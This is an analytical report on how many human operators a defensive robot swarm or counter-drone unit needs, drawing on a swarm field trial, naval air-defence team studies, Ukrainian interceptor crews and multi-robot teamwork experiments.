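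The paper states in one passage that nobody recorded data from this shift, but its tables list 1,046 workload estimates, none of which indicate overload. The detailed account of the shift resolves this by explaining that the researchers measured the first commander but not the second. The average estimate is 42.2 in the table and 43.0 in the text, but the highest is below 60 in both, so the finding of no overload holds for the first commander either way.

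This shift provides little evidence about the two commanders' combined workload, and it would be a serious misreading to conclude that they handled 190 robots without overload. The second commander, who launched the prepared plan, later recalled a higher workload than usual. The microphone failed, so the researchers used a model to fill in part of the first commander's workload estimate. The log didn't record which commander gave which order, and its count of vehicles with tasks only went up. The radio network also failed several times, and in one attempt to send five drones to a well-defended target, only one took off.

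### What "100 robots" counts

On 16 November, with a single commander, the team had 91 physical vehicles ready. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them set off at least once. With the 30 simulated vehicles that joined later, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, of which at least 73 must have been physical. These are totals over a period, so fewer vehicles may have been working at any one moment. In the largest shift, the two commanders deployed 110 of their 190 vehicles.

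The trial therefore supports the figure of 100 vehicles for one commander if simulated vehicles count. The detailed records show somewhat more than 70 physical vehicles. Oregon State University reports up to 250 vehicles at once, far more than the paper records for any shift it describes in detail.

The other team in the programme, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, claims a larger number. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 physical vehicles, 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles, in November 2021. They present this as a demonstration by the team that built the system. It is good evidence that one person can give orders to a swarm of that size, but the number alone doesn't show how well that person understood what the swarm was doing.

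### The missing part of the workload

The commanders' main task was to look at a crowded display, but the researchers couldn't measure how hard their eyes were working, because an eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset. They used an average value from an older model of one person supervising one large drone. The formula was:

estimated workload = 100 × (measured parts + average values for the missing parts) ÷ 70.4

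The 70.4 is the highest workload in that older model. If the measured parts add up to 30 and the missing part is set at 12 (both values are invented), dividing the total by 70.4 and multiplying by 100 gives 59.7, just below overload. If the commander was searching the display much harder and the missing part should have been 16, the result would be 65.3, which is in overload.

This weakens the trial's main result more than a small measurement error would. A commander probably looks at more things when the swarm is larger, but the value for looking was the same for two vehicles as for 100. The estimates could still rise with heart rate or speech, but they couldn't reflect the extra looking, which is the most direct effect of adding robots.

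Other parts of the estimate were also incomplete. The researchers had no usable recording of speech for several shifts. In the five shifts where the noise meter worked at all, it worked for only about a fifth of the readings, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average.

The software can also overestimate workload, because stress and tiredness raise the heart rate and the software can count this as physical work. At 10:43 on 16 November, during the overload of 3 minutes and 35 seconds, it put the commander's physical workload at 63, although the commander was making little physical effort. The commander's own ratings then gave an overall workload of only 39. Because the errors go both ways, the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3%, and the second decimal place in the paper's figure means very little.

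The commanders' ratings don't settle the matter either, because the researchers asked for them about every ten minutes and so missed most of the short peaks, including the longest one. The researchers also didn't test what the commanders knew about the situation. They report that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no score, such as the share of threats the swarm found.

### The people around the commander

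Although one person gave the orders, many people kept the swarm running. Team members set out the robots, swapped drone batteries every 10 to 20 minutes, and watched for danger in the field. One ran the dispatcher in another part of the site. Another walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" robots put out of action during the exercise. The experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander.

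Most of these people were support crew, but at least one acted more like a second operator, telling the commander which plans and orders to issue, for example to survey a particular building. The team leader also gave instructions during the difficult shift on 17 November. Adams and colleagues don't specify how many of the decisions were the commander's own. If a colleague often chose the target and the commander turned that choice into an order, the trial measured only part of what the sergeant would have to do alone.

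Both commanders had help, but they said talking to other people added to their workload. One mentioned a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. The sergeant would face similar interruptions from the radio.

Northrop Grumman's team divided the work explicitly. A swarm commander set the aims and changed the plan, a swarm operator gave the robots their orders, and a "health engineer" watched the network and dealt with faulty robots. An operations officer and support staff handled launches, repairs and safety. According to Taranta and colleagues, each role matched what they had found one person could handle without overload. By this report's definition, the team had at least two or three operators, although only one sent orders to the swarm. The team expected to need less field support as the robots improved, because much of the need came from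 short battery lives and the safety rules of the exercise.

### Coded tags instead of an enemy

The enemy in the exercise consisted mostly of printed square codes, similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes. A robot's camera read a code, and the software looked up what it stood for, such as a civilian, a bomb or a hostile fighter. Some codes came with a radio beacon that could disable a robot that got too close. The display then showed a symbol and a ring around the threat.

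The codes were a sensible way to test a large swarm with cheap robots, and they did cause trouble. On 16 November, the codes put many vehicles out of action soon after launch, and the commander had to work out what was left. The organisers also changed the codes between shifts. But during a shift the codes didn't track the swarm or move into gaps it had left, and none was disguised as something else. Once a camera had read a code correctly, nobody had to judge whether it was a decoy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the radio links weak.

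The trial also differed from an attack in its timing. The swarm was advancing on stationary codes, and the commander decided when each phase would begin. The commander could spend three and a half minutes finding out which robots were still working without the codes getting any closer. In the earlier example of drones approaching the depot from the north and the east, the first would arrive in 150 seconds, before an overload of that length had ended. An overloaded sergeant might still make the right decision in time, but the trial did not test that.

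The trial makes it plausible that one well-trained person could send orders to all 48 robots at the depot, given a plan prepared in advance, software that could choose the robots for each task, and other people to look after the machines. But the trial never required a commander to assess two approaching threats before either arrived, so its 3% figure can't be used to estimate how often the sergeant would be overloaded.

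## How many decisions an attack from several directions demands

If one person can send orders to all 48 robots, the number of robots no longer settles how many people the depot needs. What probably settles it is the number of separate decisions that fall due at about the same time. The argument for this has four premises:

- An operator works on one decision at a time.
- Each decision takes up a certain amount of the operator's time.
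- Each decision has a deadline, and a decision made after it is useless.
- The number of decisions depends on the attack, however many robots the defenders have.

If all four premises are true, a unit has too few operators whenever the decisions due by a certain moment take more time than its operators have until then. Doubling the number of robots wouldn't change that. None of the premises is completely true, but a simple calculation shows what they imply and how much it matters when one fails.

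### Twelve groups in 60 seconds

Decision time is the operator time that one decision takes. An operator can complete as many decisions as whole decision times fit into the decision window:

decisions per operator = decision window ÷ decision time, rounded down

operators = number of decisions ÷ decisions per operator, rounded up

The first result is rounded down because a decision still unfinished at the deadline is useless. The second is rounded up because the unit can only assign whole people.

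Suppose 12 hostile groups approach the depot, three from each of four directions. Each group requires one decision, which takes an operator 20 seconds and must be finished within 60 seconds of the group appearing. These values are invented. If the groups all appear at once, each operator can complete three decisions in time, so the depot needs four operators. The table compares this case with three variations.

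| Situation | Decisions | Operator time per decision | Decisions per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 groups appear together | 12 | 20 seconds | 3 | 4 |
| They appear together, and one decision covers each axis | 4 | 20 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| They appear 20 seconds apart | 12 | 20 seconds | One every 20 seconds | 1, with no slack |
| They appear together, and each decision needs 10 more seconds because the operator has switched axes | 12 | 30 seconds | 2 | 6 |

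The same 12 groups can therefore require from one to six operators, and the calculation doesn't use the number of robots at the depot.

The single operator in the third row finishes each decision just as the next group appears, so they are busy 100% of the time, well above the 70% or so at which performance dropped in the missile experiment. They also have no spare time to catch up. If each decision took 25 seconds instead of 20, the operator would fall five seconds further behind with every group. The first eight decisions would still be in time, but the ninth would be five seconds late and the twelfth 20 seconds late.

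Small changes also matter when the groups appear together. At 21 seconds per decision, an operator can make only two in the window, so the number of operators needed rises from four to six. Faster decisions would reduce that number. The US Air Force claims that AI tools sped up a staff's decisions seven-fold in a wargame, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. If that held for decisions like these, one operator could make all 12.

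### How well the premises hold

People can think about only one decision at a time, but they can often start another while they wait. Santoro and Kieras (2005), in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*, describe a US Navy workstation for questioning approaching aircraft by radio. Once the operator approves a message, a synthetic voice reads it out while the operator can turn to other tasks. The decision time in the formula should therefore include only the seconds that need the operator's attention, even if the whole exchange lasts much longer.

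Decision times aren't fixed either, because people can hurry. An operator who cuts each decision from 20 seconds to 15 can make four a minute, so three operators can deal with all 12 groups. But they will presumably make more mistakes, so a planner should measure decision time at the error rate the unit is willing to accept, not at the operator's fastest pace.

Deadlines are rarely as sharp as the formula assumes. If each decision takes 21 seconds, four operators would finish their last ones only three seconds late. The unit may well accept that delay rather than find two more operators if a robot would still meet the drone, only 60 metres closer to the fence, but it needs all six operators if the drone would already have hit the fuel tanks.

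The premise about the robots is the weakest, because robots create work of their own when they break down. In the earlier example, each robot had a fault every two hours that took the sergeant a minute to handle. With 48 robots, this adds an average of 24 seconds of work to every minute. The 12 decisions already take 240 seconds, which is all the time four operators have in a minute, so the faults raise the total to 264 seconds. Four operators are still enough if the faults can wait until the attack is over. Otherwise the depot needs a fifth, and the number of operators does depend on the number of robots.

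### Can one decision cover a whole axis?

Grouping the decisions by axis halves the number of operators in the example, so the estimate depends heavily on whether grouping is realistic. It works if the same decision is right for every group on an axis. If three flights of identical drones are heading for the northern fence, and the sergeant has enough robots for all of them, the order "stop everything from the north" covers all three.

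Giving one order per axis fails if one of the three groups is a decoy, a rescue helicopter or a friendly drone returning home. The sergeant then has to look at each group before giving the order, so the method saves little or nothing. Naval operators usually face this kind of mixture. In the scenario that Santoro and Kieras used, airliners, friendly aircraft and possibly hostile ones shared the sky, and the operator questioned suspicious aircraft one by one. One order per axis works better at a depot near the front, where no civilian aircraft fly.

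A decision about three groups may also take longer than a decision about one. If it takes 30 seconds or less, an operator can deal with two axes in the window, and two operators are enough. If it takes 31 to 60 seconds, each operator can deal with only one axis, and the depot needs four operators, as many as when they decided about each group separately. Giving one order per axis therefore saves people in this example only if the sergeant can judge a whole side in half the decision window.

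### The cost of turning to another side

Reorientation time is how long an operator takes to understand a different axis after turning to it. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, discuss the more general problem of recovering from interruptions, which they say disrupt people's awareness of the situation in many kinds of work, from monitoring airspace to fighting wildfires. They look for displays that would help people regain that awareness.

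The ten-second delay in the example is an assumption, but even a delay this short raises the number of operators from four to six. Each of the six makes two decisions and spends 20 of the 60 seconds finding out what is happening on a new side.

Operators who each stay on one axis avoid most of this delay. But in the example even one reorientation takes too long, since its ten seconds and three decisions of 20 seconds add up to 70 seconds. Four operators are enough only if each one is already following the right axis when the groups appear. An operator who was watching the search in the village would be too late for the third decision.

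If each axis requires only one decision, switching does no harm in this example. Each of the two operators handles two axes, and two 30-second decisions just fit into the window.

### What the bound leaves out

The formula gives the smallest number of operators who could meet every deadline if nothing went wrong and the decisions were divided perfectly among them. That division is easy when every axis has three groups and harder when the attack is uneven.

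Real groups arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, averaging one every 20 seconds, about 35% of minutes will bring four or more groups, but the sergeant can complete only three decisions a minute. Quieter minutes don't make up for this, because the sergeant can't decide about groups that haven't appeared yet, so the backlog would tend to grow in a long attack.

False alarms and feints need decisions too. A flock of birds can take the sergeant as long to judge as a flight of drones, and a good feint may need a second look. Four extra decisions would raise the total to 16 and the number of operators needed to six. Sending four cheap decoys may be an attacker's easiest way to force the defenders to find two more people or miss some deadlines.

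A decision about one axis can also create work on another. If the sergeant sends the eastern robots to help in the north, someone has to decide again what to do in the east with fewer robots. The formula leaves out these repeat decisions because it counts each decision as finished once an operator has made it.

Poor communications leave operators less time to decide. At Fort Campbell, the robots' reported positions were sometimes at least half a minute old. If reports about the enemy reached the depot 30 seconds late, only 30 of the 60 seconds would remain. Each operator could then complete one decision, so the depot would need 12 operators.

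The formula also counts every finished decision, whether or not it is correct. If an operator is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 12 decisions are right is only 54%. Some of these mistakes can be very serious. During the Iranian attacks in March 2026, a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15 fighters, according to The National's *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences* (2026). It isn't clear that the pilot had too many decisions to make, but the case shows why a unit can't skip identification to save time.

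Nearly all these omissions make the formula's answer too low. The main exception is that defenders may leave some threats alone, such as a drone that will crash in an empty field. That reduces the number of responses, but someone still has to judge where the drone will land.

### Six people for a ship's air defence

Navies have studied this problem for decades, because a warship may have to deal with many aircraft at once and has only a few minutes for each. One of the main American programmes was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe its standard air-defence team of six: the commanding officer, the tactical action officer, an air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator, an identification supervisor and an electronic warfare supervisor.

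These six people do different parts of the same decisions, whereas the operators in the formula each take a share of the aircraft. For example, one of the six identifies an aircraft while another follows its electronic emissions. It would therefore be wrong to multiply six people by three decisions each and conclude that the team can handle 18 aircraft a minute.

The final TADMUS experiment was to compare eight teams using standard simulators with eight that also had a new decision aid and extra training. Each team faced four half-hour scenarios in the Persian Gulf. Because every team had six people, the experiment could test whether the aid and training helped, but not whether five people could do the work of six. Earlier experiments in the programme tested training mostly with teams of three and five, and the decision aid with pairs of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer.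 Johnston and colleagues report that both the training and the aid improved performance under stress.

Ships may have needed such large teams partly because of their equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests which suggested that existing systems served even experienced decision makers poorly in intense scenarios close to shore.

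Johnston and colleagues also describe a situation in which more people would not have helped. The rules of engagement required the team to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft was often close enough to fire before it left that airspace. The defenders had detected it long before, but the rules left them almost no time when a warning was both allowed and useful. A planner who counted from the moment of detection would badly overestimate the time available for a warning.

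### Smaller teams with a better workstation

The US Navy later tried to reduce its teams. For a planned class of destroyers, it wanted to cut the whole crew from 350 people to 95. As part of that effort, its researchers designed the multi-modal watchstation, a desk with several screens and software that helped operators keep track of their tasks.

Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, compares eight teams that used the existing Aegis air-defence equipment with eight smaller teams that used the new workstation. Six of the smaller teams had a basic version and two had an enhanced one. The smaller teams varied less than the Aegis teams in how quickly and accurately they reported new aircraft, and the two teams with the enhanced version missed only one report between them.

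The two groups of teams differed most clearly in how they dealt with one aircraft. Over several minutes, its movements increasingly suggested that it was hostile, and then it attacked with a missile. Only one of the eight Aegis teams noticed the important changes in its course, speed and altitude, only two questioned or warned it, and seven fired at the missile. All eight teams with the new workstation noticed the changes, questioned or warned the aircraft, and fired at the missile.

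Most of the Aegis teams therefore still made the last decision, but they had missed the earlier ones that would have prepared them for it. Osga points out that this left them less time to react and made the defence riskier. In terms of the bound, the aircraft required a series of decisions, and missing the early ones pushed the work into the last few seconds. If the same thing happened on four sides of the depot, decisions that could have been minutes apart would all have to be made at once.

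Expert observers also found that the smaller crews were no more overloaded than the larger ones. But the observers knew which equipment each team was using, and about a year passed between the two sets of tests. Osga calculated that a proper statistical comparison would need more than 20 teams. Because team size and equipment changed together, the results suggest that a smaller team can manage with better tools, not that the Aegis teams had too many people.

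### Seventy aircraft and 22 decisions

Santoro and Kieras replaced the people with software to try to overcome the small number of teams. Their simulated operators looked at a screen, remembered, listened and clicked at roughly human speed. The scenario lasted about an hour and a half and included 70 tracks, the symbols for aircraft and other objects on the screen. Experts had determined beforehand that the operator responsible for radio messages should question 12 tracks and warn ten.

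Without help, the simulated operators had to search the screen for aircraft that needed attention. In a second version of the workstation, a task manager watched every track and listed the tasks that were due. Santoro and Kieras report these results for the operator who sent the messages:

| Simulated team | Queries sent | Queries in time | Average delay of queries | Warnings sent | Warnings in time | Average delay of warnings |
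|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task manager, three members working separately | 75% | 58% | 423 seconds | 100% | 100% | 164 seconds |
| No task manager, four members sharing information | 67% | 58% | 367 seconds | 90% | 100% | 189 seconds |
| Task manager, three members working separately | 100% | 75% | 237 seconds | 100% | 90% | 117 seconds |
| Task manager, messages only on a coordinator's orders | 100% | 75% | 284 seconds | 100% | 50% | 185 seconds |

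(The four-member team can't have sent all ten warnings in time if it sent only nine, so that 100% is probably a share of the warnings it did send.)

These results support part of the argument about decisions, since 70 tracks led to only 22 queries and warnings, or about one every four minutes. But the simulated operators without a task manager sent many of the queries late or not at all. The formula leaves out the time it takes to notice that a decision is due. In the simulation, someone had to notice this among dozens of tracks, most of which needed no message. Harmless aircraft can therefore add work without adding decisions, because they make it harder to find the aircraft that require one.

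The last two rows show that an extra approval step can slow a team down. The operator sent nine of the ten warnings in time when working alone, but only five when a coordinator had to order each one, and each decision then took up two people's time. The comparison of three members with four is less useful, because the simulated members of the larger team also searched the screen less efficiently.

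Santoro and Kieras conclude that a team of three with a task manager can send all the required messages, and they suggest that the task manager might replace a whole team member. These conclusions apply to a simulation in which people follow instructions exactly. When real teams tried the task manager, experienced crews tended to go back to their usual chain of command, so those tests didn't clearly show whether it helped. A real team would also have at least two more members, one to manage friendly aircraft and one to supervise. The simulation therefore doesn't show that three people can defend a ship. It also doesn't cover an attack as fast as the one on the depot, because some of its messages could be delayed by minutes and still be in time.

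### Ukrainian crews and their interceptors

The attacks on Ukraine are much larger than those in the naval scenarios. Russia fired about 55,000 attack drones at the country in 2025, according to The National, or about 150 a day. But the bound depends on how many reach one crew's area in the same minute, which the daily average doesn't show.

Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. A representative of the manufacturer TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine (*Як дрони-перехоплювачі полюють на "Шахеди"*, 2026) that a crew usually consists of a drone operator, a navigator and several radar specialists. The radar supplies the target's position, and the interceptor flies towards it. When the interceptor is close enough for its software to recognise the Shahed, the operator presses a button to lock on, and the interceptor steers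 itself the rest of the way.

The crew needs 10 to 30 minutes to set up its equipment, so they have to be in position before the alarm. The hardest part comes after take-off, when the crew has to find the target by eye and steer the interceptor onto the right course. Until the interceptor locks on, the operator can't do much else.

A newer system automates most of this flying. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the operator watches the targets on a screen, selects one and orders the attack, according to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*, a Romanian report. The software then plans the route, identifies the drone and locks on. Ukraine has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region.

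Suppose an operator takes five minutes to guide each interceptor by hand, and so can deal with two drones in ten minutes. With the new system, the interceptors would fly themselves. If selecting a target and ordering the attack took only 20 seconds, the same operator could deal with 30 drones in ten minutes, provided enough interceptors were ready to launch. These durations are invented for illustration. The operator would still make one decision for each target, so the work would grow with the number of attackers.

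A search found no published figure for how many interceptors one Ukrainian operator handles at a time. Descriptions of the two methods suggest that an operator handles one interceptor with the older method, at least until the interceptor locks on, and possibly several with the newer one.

The operator no longer has to be near the launch site. Pakhnyuk (2026), in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*, reports that more than ten manufacturers have built remote control into their interceptors, so pilots can work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. In principle, a pilot with nothing to do in one region could help in another, which would even out the workload when drones arrive at random. But pilots would need time to reorient each time they switched regions, and the launch site would still need people because, according to Dagens' *Ukraine reports first confirmed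 remote drone interception of Russian Shahed*, ground teams assemble and launch the drones before the remote pilot takes over.

Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that faster, jet-powered Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds per decision, as in the example, could make three decisions in a minute but none in six seconds, and adding operators wouldn't change that. Someone would have to make most of the decision in advance. Around Kyiv, each crew already has its own sector, so the gunner has only a short decision left to make.

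A third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). Defenders may have had less time to respond, and their interceptors may have been too slow to catch the drones, but the figure alone doesn't show how much either contributed.

### Drones that are already in the air

Pasika, the Ukrainian system whose drones circle over an area until the operator picks out targets, may help in a different way, by making the decision window longer. Suppose Russian vehicles come into view three kilometres from a Ukrainian position and drive towards it at 30 kilometres per hour, so they will arrive in six minutes. If a drone needs five minutes to fly from its launch site, the operator has one minute to decide. If the drone is already circling a minute away, the operator has five. At 20 seconds per decision,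 one operator can then choose 15 targets instead of three. Again, these values are all invented.

This could explain why Samosud, the National Guard operator quoted in The Straits Times, found Pasika so effective against massed assaults. If so, he didn't have to decide any faster or understand more at once. But Samosud didn't say how many targets appeared together or how many got through, so his account can't confirm the explanation.

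Sine Engineering, which makes Pasika, describes the operator's role in a similar way. In an interview republished by MEXC, its founders say that Pasika is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller. One of them says the goal is to make "one crew capable of managing many platforms", but he doesn't say how many, and he refers to a crew rather than one operator. Since the operator still identifies the targets, a massed assault from two sides would require as many decisions with Pasika as without it.

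### Iran's attacks in 2026

At the end of February 2026, Iran began attacking its neighbours in response to American and Israeli strikes. Ya Libnan's *Gulf Arab states vow responses, as Iran unloads drones and missiles* (2026) reports that Iran launched weapons towards seven countries within 36 hours. A researcher at Qatar University said this was the first time one attacker had targeted all the Gulf Cooperation Council states within 24 hours.

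In the first attacks, the United Arab Emirates shot down 132 of 137 ballistic missiles and 195 of 209 drones (Zee News, *Missiles intercepted, Drones surprise*). On 12 March, the country reported shooting down another 39 drones and 13 missiles (Daily Pakistan, *Drone hits Dubai Creek Harbour Building amid regional attacks by Iran*, 2026). By June, the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to an official quoted in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026).

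A search found no figure for how many operators handled any of these raids. The number of drones alone doesn't show how many were needed, because that also depends on when the drones arrived. *Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack* (Vasundharadevi, 2026) reports that Kuwait's air defences engaged 24 drones overnight in June. If the drones arrived evenly over eight hours, one came every 20 minutes, and a single operator could have made all the decisions. If they all appeared together, Kuwait would have needed eight operators, assuming the decision time and window from the depot example.

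These attacks also show that a defence can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of operators. Zee News attributes the drones' success to their low flight, which hid them from radar, and to their number, which overwhelmed the defenders' radars and interceptors. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official said in July that Iran had overwhelmed US air defences with a mixture of drones and advanced ballistic missiles. The missiles were very fast and some could manoeuvre. The official also said that interceptors were so scarce that US forces no longer shot at everything.

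That shortage may have created more work for the operators. The official said they let a missile through only if they judged that it wouldn't endanger American lives. To judge that, someone has to work out where each missile will land and who is there before it is too late to intercept it. With plenty of interceptors, the defenders could simply fire at every missile on its way to a base.

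## Dividing the work among several operators

The calculation for 12 hostile groups assumed that the operators would share the decisions perfectly. In practice, the unit at the depot has to choose how to share them before it knows where the attack will come from. It can give each operator one side to watch, give each operator a different part of every decision, or let all of them take the next threat from a common list.

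### One operator for each side

An operator who stays on one axis of attack doesn't lose time reorienting. If the unit also divides the robots by axis, the operators rarely have to talk to each other.

Giving each operator one side to cover works badly when the attack is uneven. Suppose the 12 groups again appear together, and each needs a 20-second decision within 60 seconds, but six groups come from the north and only two from each of the other sides. The northern operator makes three decisions in time and finishes the others after 80, 100 and 120 seconds. The other three operators finish after 40 seconds, so each has 20 seconds left. Their combined 60 seconds would equal the time needed for the three late decisions, but none of them could make even one in time, because each would need ten seconds to understand the situation in the north and another 20 to decide.

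They should still help if the deadline isn't strict. All three late decisions would then be ready after 70 seconds, so the slowest would be ten seconds late instead of 60. Drones flying at 20 metres per second would get 200 metres closer during that delay instead of 1,200.

If the deadline is strict, the unit needs floating operators, who are not assigned to a side and go where they are needed. A floating operator spends ten seconds understanding the situation in the north and then makes two decisions, which takes 50 seconds. With only one floating operator, one decision would therefore be late. Two are enough, bringing the total to six operators.

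| Arrangement | Operators | Decisions in time, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed operator per side | 4 | 9 |
| The same, plus one floating operator | 5 | 11 |
| The same, plus one operator already following the north | 5 | 12 |
| One fixed operator per side, plus two floating operators | 6 | 12 |
| Two fixed operators per side | 8 | 12 |

Five operators would be enough if the unit could predict which side the attacker would favour. If operators couldn't move between sides, the unit would need eight to be ready for six groups on any side. Six operators can handle the 12 groups however the attacker divides them, as long as those with spare time help on other sides. Even an operator who has to reorient before every decision can make two decisions in 60 seconds. But somebody has to send each helper to the right side immediately, and the northern operator is too busy to ask for help.

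### Sensing, vehicles and engagement

The unit can also divide each decision into parts, as the naval air-defence teams did. One operator works out what a group is (sensing), another finds robots that can reach it (vehicles), and a third decides whether to attack it (engagement). Each operator needs to learn only one job. Only one of them gives orders to the robots, so two operators can't send the same robot to different places.

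When each operator handles only one part of a decision, some have to wait for others. If sensing takes ten of the 20 seconds and the other two parts take five each, the first group is finished after 20 seconds and another follows every ten. The three specialists would complete five decisions in a minute, whereas three operators making whole decisions would complete nine. Adding a second person for sensing would raise the specialists' total to nine, but four all-round operators could complete 12.

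Specialists can make up for this if practice makes them faster. If the sensing operator needed only five seconds per group, the three specialists would complete ten decisions in a minute, one more than three all-round operators. However, a delay at one stage holds up every later stage. An attacker who sends decoys overloads the sensing operator while the other two wait. The sensing operator, who has the least time to spare, also loses time reorienting with each turn from one side to another.

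*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) compared specialists with all-round operators. Ten three-person teams each supervised nine simulated vehicles and dealt with 16 contacts, identifying each one before dropping aid to it if it was friendly or neutralising it if it was a threat. Each specialist had all three vehicles of one type (scouting, rescue or attack). Each all-round operator had one vehicle of each type and could deal with any contact.

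The specialists did better when a new contact appeared every 30 seconds, but the all-round operators did better when contacts came in two bursts, around 75 and 225 seconds into the trial. An attack on the depot would be more like the bursts. The paper also reports that specialists were significantly better overall, but its printed statistics contradict each other. With these sample sizes, the F value of 1.484 gives a p-value of about 0.24, not the printed value of less than 0.01. The difference between steady arrivals and bursts is better supported.

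The all-round operators often duplicated each other's work. Two vehicles went to the same contact an average of about 17 times per trial, compared with 10 for the specialists. In one trial, an operator sent vehicles to four contacts that colleagues had already claimed. All three of that operator's vehicles then stood idle, even though another contact had no vehicle assigned to it. Contacts waited less time when teams exchanged more messages.

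Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, used data from this kind of experiment to build a computer model of a team. They wanted to know whether a team achieves as much as its members would separately. In the model, events arrive, a rule assigns them to operators according to the team's structure, and each operator takes time to deal with them. The model reproduced the results for both team structures and both patterns of arrival, but this is a weak test because the same data was used to build it. Cummings and Mekdeci wrote that they needed more data before they could be confident in its predictions. A planner can't yet use it to work out how many operators the depot needs.

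### One queue for everybody

In a shared queue, any free operator takes the next threat, whichever side it comes from. Nobody sits idle while threats wait, and the unit doesn't have to guess where the attack will be heaviest. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey cite a mathematical proof that randomly arriving tasks wait less on average in one common queue than in a separate queue for each worker. The proof assumes that tasks take no longer to complete when workers share a queue.

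The gain can be large. Suppose groups arrive at random on four sides, one every 40 seconds on each side on average, and decisions take 20 seconds on average but vary widely. Standard queueing formulas then give these averages:

| Arrangement | Wait before an operator starts | Time until the decision is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator handles one side | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Shared queue, no reorientation | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |
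| Shared queue, 10 seconds of reorientation for three decisions in four | 9 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Shared queue, 10 seconds of reorientation for every decision | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |

If operators need ten seconds to reorient themselves, a shared queue loses nearly all of its advantage or becomes a disadvantage, because the delay lengthens each decision and keeps the next group waiting. A shared queue therefore works better for tasks that an operator can understand almost immediately, such as freeing a stuck robot, than for threats whose meaning depends on what else is happening on the same side.

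Gao and her colleagues also tested the two arrangements with 24 pairs of people and 24 simulated robots that searched a building for victims. Half of the pairs split the robots, 12 to each person, and the other half shared all 24. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

Pairs who shared the robots and pairs who divided them didn't differ significantly in how many victims they found or missed. Those who shared reported lower workload, and the difference was clearest for the busier member of each pair. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli suggest that people with their own robots felt more pressure because nobody else would catch a victim they missed.

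Pairs who shared the robots talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, or about seven seconds a minute, compared with 53 seconds per session for pairs who did not share them. An operator at the depot with three 20-second decisions to make in a minute has no time to talk. But the talk seems to have been useful, since among the pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors.

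The researchers then used a simulation to vary how evenly the victims were spread. Sharing all the robots balanced the work better than giving each operator half of them when most of the victims appeared on the cameras of one half. When the victims were evenly spread, separate halves worked at least as well, especially if one of the simulated operators sometimes took a break and left the shared work to the other. Sharing also helped when one operator was much slower. The slow operator worked about three times as long as the other with separate robots, but only about one and a half times as long with shared robots.

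In some sessions, software suggested that people move on after 30 seconds with one robot. In others, it forced them to switch five seconds later. Pairs with separate robots took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim on the map after the victim appeared when they had no such help, 88 seconds with the suggestion and 129 seconds with the forced switch. The researchers think people lost time finding their bearings again. Software for the depot should therefore be cautious about pulling operators away from a half-finished decision. All three averages exceed the depot's 60-second window, although the people in the experiment had no such deadline.

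### What pairs choose when nobody tells them

*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar search by pairs of operators who planned the robots' routes themselves. Pairs in which each operator controlled 12 robots searched a larger area than pairs who shared control of all 24, but did not find more victims.

In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) added software that planned the routes. The software improved the results but may have weakened people's awareness of the situation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) call the effects of dividing or sharing the robots "equivocal" in *Teams for Teams*, which apparently describes the same experiment.

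Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, looked more closely at the 30 pairs who shared their robots. Left to organise themselves, 11 pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two halves, and seven did something in between. Nine of the 15 pairs who had to plan the routes themselves split the robots, compared with three of the 15 pairs with automatic planning.

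The pairs with joint control found more victims and marked them more accurately than the pairs who split the robots, but they missed more of the victims that appeared on their cameras. This is weak evidence for joint control, because eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic planning, which improved results by itself. Joint control still had a small advantage in victims found per area searched after the researchers accounted for the planning. But the pairs chose their own strategy, so the better pairs may have preferred joint control.

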